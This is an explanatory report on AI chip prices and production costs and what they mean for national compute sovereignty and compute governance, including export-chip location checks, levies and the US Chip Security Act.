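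**The European Union.** The EU's AI factories are built around public supercomputers, and its planned gigafactories are much larger. In 2025, the European Commission announced €20 billion for up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. At the B200 costs above, five sites would cost about $39 billion, so they would also need a lot of private money.

The EU's gigafactories are also late. The Commission had 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, the month OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 GB200s, as many as the EU plans for one gigafactory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun on any gigafactory. They put the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5%.

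In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Each licence would provide about twice the computing power of India's entire pool, even if all of India's chips were H100s.

Quick construction and wealthy state-backed investors are probably more important attractions of the Gulf than cheap energy, its best-known one. Cheap energy saves only about $1,200 a year per GPU compared with a country where power is expensive. An investor that can accept a 6% return instead of 15% cuts costs by four times as much.

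The Gulf also faces a serious security risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United Arab Emirates would fall to fourth in their ranking if the war in the Middle East delayed projects by a year and a half. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as targets.

### Brazil

Brazil's high interest rates show why a country can attract data centres without its own companies owning many chips. The central bank kept its benchmark rate at 15% throughout the second half of 2025, and businesses pay more than the benchmark. Borrowing was expensive even after subtracting inflation of around 5%.

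Brazil is also one of the five countries covered by the US licensing rule of November 2026, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals because it exempts users with American headquarters. An American hyperscaler can build in São Paulo with money it raised at home and without waiting for a licence. A Brazilian company has to borrow at local rates, or take on the currency risk of a dollar loan, and then wait for the US government to decide on a licence.

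### Is it better to own chips or rent them abroad?

At the early-December rent of $6.62 an hour, owning a B200 is cheaper than renting one for a company that borrows at 6% and uses the chip at least 28% of the time. At 15% interest, the company has to use it at least 36% of the time. If rents fell to $2.55 an hour, about what a large American owner needs to charge, those thresholds would rise to 72% and 95%. For a country with expensive credit, chips bought during the shortage could cost more than renting once the shortage is over.

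Owning GPUs makes costs easier to predict. Juspay's co-founder said that the usage allowances in AI subscriptions had already shrunk to a fifth of their peak. A company that runs free models on its own GPUs pays the same however much it uses them, and no cloud provider can double its rent when a contract ends. But the company first has to find the money, electricity and engineers.

Renting avoids those problems, but mostly for customers in richer countries. The United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud exports, according to the World Bank. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of those American exports, and upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil bought 14%. Lower-middle-income countries, including India, bought 2%, and low-income countries' share rounded to zero.

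Legal control over data depends on which company stores it as well as where it is stored. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. In June 2025, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that it couldn't guarantee that US authorities would not obtain data stored in France (ciphertalk, *Sovereign Compute*). American companies now sell "sovereign" services that give customers more control over where their data is stored and who runs the system. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that these services often change how a country depends on foreign companies without ending that dependence.

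A country that owns its chips avoids some of these risks, because another government can cut off a cloud account more easily than it can take away chips that have already arrived. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to restrict a continent that already had a large share of the world's compute. But that advantage wouldn't last long without new deliveries. If hardware lasts five and a half years, a country has to replace nearly a fifth of it every year, and almost everything it might buy comes from American or Chinese companies.

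Most countries can combine owned and rented computing. A government could own enough chips for its tax records, health data and defence, and rent the rest. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, a 2026 paper, likewise treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to carefully managed dependence.

### If chips cost half as much

If Nvidia halved its prices during the shortage, most of the discount would go to the buyers who already get most of the chips, mainly the American hyperscalers. A start-up in Bangalore that rents its GPUs would save nothing, and more companies would join the queue for chips.

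If prices instead halved because supply had caught up, waiting times would shrink and rents would fall, which would help companies that can't afford to own chips. The 1,000-GPU cluster would cost $61 million instead of $78.9 million. Its yearly cost would fall by 24% at 6% interest and 23% at 15%, so the company borrowing at 15% would still pay almost a third more than its rival borrowing at 6%.

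A GB200 rack would still cost about $1.9 million, too much for most universities in poorer countries. Chinese companies still could not buy the best American chips, and Brazilian ones would still need a licence. Countries with unreliable grids would have to build power plants before they could use the chips. Their companies could rent chips abroad, however, if they had a good internet connection and enough dollars.

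## What does the gap between price and cost mean for compute governance?

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the hardware it needs. It assumes that the most dangerous models need a lot of computation, that few organisations have that much, and that governments can find out which ones do. If chips sold for what they cost to make, more organisations could afford to train such models. Whether that would undermine compute governance depends on how much it relies on high prices.

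Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data, code or a trained model, but a chip is a physical object that one company can't use while another is using it. Governments can also count chips and spot large data centres, and only a few companies make the chips. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could use these facts to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules.

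A high price isn't one of the properties they rely on, and they mention it mainly to show that the rules wouldn't affect small users. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they wrote that this much computing would cost at least $100 million in the cloud. But the inputs in their footnote give about $520 million for 10^26 operations. The same inputs give about $100 million for GPT-4, which took a fifth as many.

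### What $1 billion buys

At $35,000 each, $1 billion buys about 28,600 B200s. At the production cost of $6,400, it would buy about 156,000, or 5.5 times as many.

The difference shrinks when the cost of installing the chips is included. A B200 costs about $78,900 to put into operation, including its share of the rack, network and building. If the chip sold at production cost, that would fall to $50,300. So $1 billion would pay for 19,900 installed GPUs instead of 12,700, an increase of 57%.

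The full gap between price and cost matters to a government that wants to hide chips and use them later. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile hardware beforehand. Stored chips don't need power or cooling, so a stockpile could be 5.5 times as large for the same money.

During a shortage, though, a lower price wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Suppose ten companies each have $1 billion to spend and Nvidia has 286,000 chips to sell. At $35,000 per chip, they would buy all of them. At $6,400, they would order 1.56 million, but each company would still get an average of 28,600 and have $817 million left. Some buyers would probably resell theirs at a profit.

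### What it costs to reach a regulatory threshold

Regulators usually define a large training run by how many operations it uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, used 10^26.

The next table estimates what such runs cost on B200s. It assumes that training uses 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at 2.25 petaFLOPS, and achieves 30% of that speed, the share Sastry and colleagues used.

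| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| B200 hours | 4.1 million | 41 million |
| Cost to a large owner today ($2.04 an hour) | $8 million | $84 million |
| Same, with chips at production cost ($1.26) | $5 million | $52 million |
| Cost to rent in early December 2026 ($6.62) | $27 million | $272 million |

Nvidia's gross profit on the chips adds $32 million to an owner's cost for the larger run. A cut in chip prices would save renters nothing while the shortage keeps rents high. If the shortage ended and chips also sold at production cost, a cloud company that rented out its chips 80% of the time could charge $1.58 an hour, and the larger run would cost a renter $65 million.

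Nobody knows how many organisations have budgets of each size. Suppose the number that can spend a given amount halves each time that amount doubles. For every ten organisations that can afford 10^26 operations on their own chips today, 16 could if chips sold at production cost. For every ten that can afford to rent that much compute today, 42 could if chips sold at production cost and the shortage ended.

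The number of models above the thresholds was already likely to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 24 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. Its median forecast for 2028 was 165 models above the EU's threshold. One company can train several models, so the number of companies would be smaller.

If more companies crossed a compute threshold, regulators would have more work but would still know whom to regulate. Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they allow a dangerous model to stay below the threshold.

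### How much time does a high price buy?

The main objection to relying on price is that the cost of any given ability falls quickly anyway. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

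Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, or $84 million of computing time for someone who owns the chips, and that a dollar buys 49% more computation each year. The cost would fall below $1 million in about three years at the slow end of Barnett's range and in one year at the fast end. If chips sold at production cost, this would happen about four months sooner in the slow case and six weeks sooner in the fast one.

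The end of the shortage would matter more for renters. Together with chips at production cost, it would bring the date forward by nearly a year in the slow case and four months in the fast one. A few months could be valuable if governments used them to prepare, but high prices can't delay access to an ability for long.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of cheaper computation. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, reach a higher level than before.

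For example, if the price falls from $2.04 an hour to $1.26, a company with $60 million can go from 7 × 10^25 operations to about 1.2 × 10^26, which crosses the higher threshold. A leading company with $6 billion goes from 7 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^28, so it can still use 100 times as much computation. New dangers would probably appear first in the leader's models, and regulators could look for them there before smaller companies caught up.

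A fall in Nvidia's margin would help developers that rely on its chips more than it would help Google, which already avoids that margin by using custom chips. Custom hardware widens the gap between the largest developers and the rest, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and cheaper Nvidia chips would narrow it.

The lead is also less useful if performance stops improving, since smaller companies can then catch up. A defender with a better model isn't always safe either, because even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

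*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting compute may also slow the development of better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. This gives regulators a partial answer to the objection, but only if access to chips is limited. A high price is a poor way to limit access, since the companies with the best researchers can usually pay.

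Once someone has trained a dangerous model, chip prices offer almost no protection. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a few. Even with Nvidia's margin, a server with eight Blackwell chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which many criminal groups could afford.

### High prices or few suppliers?

Price and the number of suppliers often change independently, so it is possible to compare their effects on oversight.

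| | Few sellers | Many sellers |
|---|---|---|
| High price | New Nvidia accelerators in 2026 | Blackwell servers on China's unofficial market |
| Low price | Memory chips in 2023 | Second-hand gaming cards |

A high price doesn't make chips easier to track. Memory went from a glut in 2023 to a severe shortage in 2026, but in both years a government could have asked the same three companies where the chips went. Blackwell servers are expensive, yet nobody outside the trade knows how many are in China. Their high price even makes tracking harder, because it gives middlemen a financial reason to hide their sales.

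This suggests that oversight depends mainly on having few suppliers. Barnett likewise considers it much easier to track new chips, which come from a few factories, than chips that companies have already sold. Only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, according to Sastry and colleagues, so regulators can watch these chips closely without bothering ordinary computer users.

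High margins may weaken oversight in the long run, because they attract new suppliers. Google's and Amazon's chips still come from the same factories as Nvidia's, so a regulator could count them there. Huawei's chips come from SMIC and increasingly use Chinese memory, which puts them beyond the reach of Western regulators. Export controls and Chinese policy are the main reasons for that separate supply chain, but Huawei's high prices help pay for it.

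Cheaper chips would probably lead to more small sites, which cost more per chip to inspect. Assuming an inspection costs $50,000, it adds $5 per chip at a site with 10,000 GPUs and $6,250 per chip at a site with eight. For now, five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few hundred inspections could cover a large share of it.

The other objection is that high prices concentrate power in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and high prices cause it without any public decision about who should be excluded. They shut out universities and small countries before they shut out a hostile government. DeepSeek still plans to order Huawei chips that would cost $6 billion at the quoted price, so high prices haven't kept out a determined company either.

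Supporters of compute governance can reply that it requires few chip manufacturers but can work with many users. A university could rent 1,000 GPUs cheaply while the government still tracked anyone using 20,000. This reply holds only if the government does the tracking, which costs money.

### What location checks would cost

Many proposals for tracking chips start with their location. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 500 km each way, so the chip can't be in China.

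A late answer proves much less, because the owner may have added a delay or the network may be slow. The check also fails if someone steals the chip's key or takes over the server.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The first year would cost $0.60 to $2.30 per chip if spread over the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, or $3.50 to $13.50 per chip if spread over only a million exported chips. Nvidia makes a gross profit of $28,600 on each B200.

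They expect that governments could start using the method within about a year. Engineers have already made a basic version work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a longer estimate of two to four years.

Pings don't work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, so they wouldn't reveal the stockpiles Barnett worries about. They also can't show who is renting a chip. Site inspections can fail too. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to Supermicro put serial-number stickers on dummy servers that stood in for real ones that had gone to China, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

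Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 chips and diverted a tenth of them. If inspectors ask for 30, the chance that the company still has all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Losing a chip for a week costs its owner about $1,100 in rent, so the check would cost about $33,000, or about $3 for each of the 10,000 chips, plus shipping and embassy staff. It would cost more for Blackwell racks because each board holds several chips.

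Stronger safeguards would put security circuits on the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these could take up less than 1% of an H100's area. A 1% increase in the cost of a B200's logic dies would be about $9. The delay is a bigger drawback than the expense, because development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

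Older chips may not be secure enough for an international agreement, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that countries might have to replace them. Nvidia's margin would matter most in that case. Replacing a million chips with B200s would cost $35 billion at Nvidia's price and $6.4 billion at production cost.

| Measure | Cost per chip | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location checks | $0.60 to $13.50 in the first year | Chipmaker |
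| Random returns | About $3, plus shipping and staff | Chip owner and government |
| Security circuits | About $9, plus development | Chipmaker |
| Replacing an insecure chip | $6,400 to $35,000 | Owner, unless a government pays |

### A levy on chips

A levy could pay for enforcement. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, which is $76 for each chip Nvidia makes in 2026, or 0.2% of the price of a B200.

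During the shortage, Nvidia would probably bear most of a small levy. Once supply catches up, a fixed levy works like a higher production cost, so it would raise the price by $38 if demand is linear and by about $420 if its elasticity is constant.

A levy based on price would favour companies that design their own chips. At 1%, the buyer of a B200 would pay up to $350, while Google would pay $120 on a comparable TPU v7. Companies could also reduce what they owe by selling chips cheaply to their own subsidiaries. Governments could avoid both problems by basing the levy on a chip's computing performance instead.

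Money from a levy could also pay for public compute. If all of Nvidia's 2026 chips sold for $35,000, a 1% levy would raise about $2.1 billion, enough to put 26,000 B200s into operation at today's prices. India's subsidised pool has about 38,000 GPUs, many of them older.

A government could instead ask Nvidia for 1% of its chips, or 59,000 a year. They would cost Nvidia only $380 million to make, but during the shortage each one would replace a sale to someone else, so Nvidia would lose the full $2.1 billion it could have sold them for. The margin can pay for public compute during a shortage, but other buyers would get fewer chips. After the shortage, supplying the extra chips would cost Nvidia little more than making them.

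### The chip security bills

The US Congress is close to requiring companies to track exported chips. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The House had not yet voted on the text, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it could do so that week.

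The bills gained support after lawmakers asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. Huang denied sharing sensitive information. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) has become less demanding since its introduction. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year and let the department choose among several methods, including pings and on-site audits.

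In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March version called only for "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to hide the fact that chips are missing. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show why surprise audits matter. The Commerce Department could still choose random audits when it writes the detailed rules.

The chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing.

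A better objection is that attackers could exploit the tracking features, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill can't require a kill switch or geofencing. That limits the damage an attacker could do, but it also means that a location check can only report a missing chip. Somebody then has to investigate, and that work is likely to account for most of the cost of enforcement.

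Chipmakers could easily afford the checks but may not pay for all of them. An amendment Huizenga (2026) offered to the defence bill in June would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for the industry to adopt the technology. If those incentives were subsidies, taxpayers would pay for something that costs Nvidia less than 0.05% of its gross profit on each chip.
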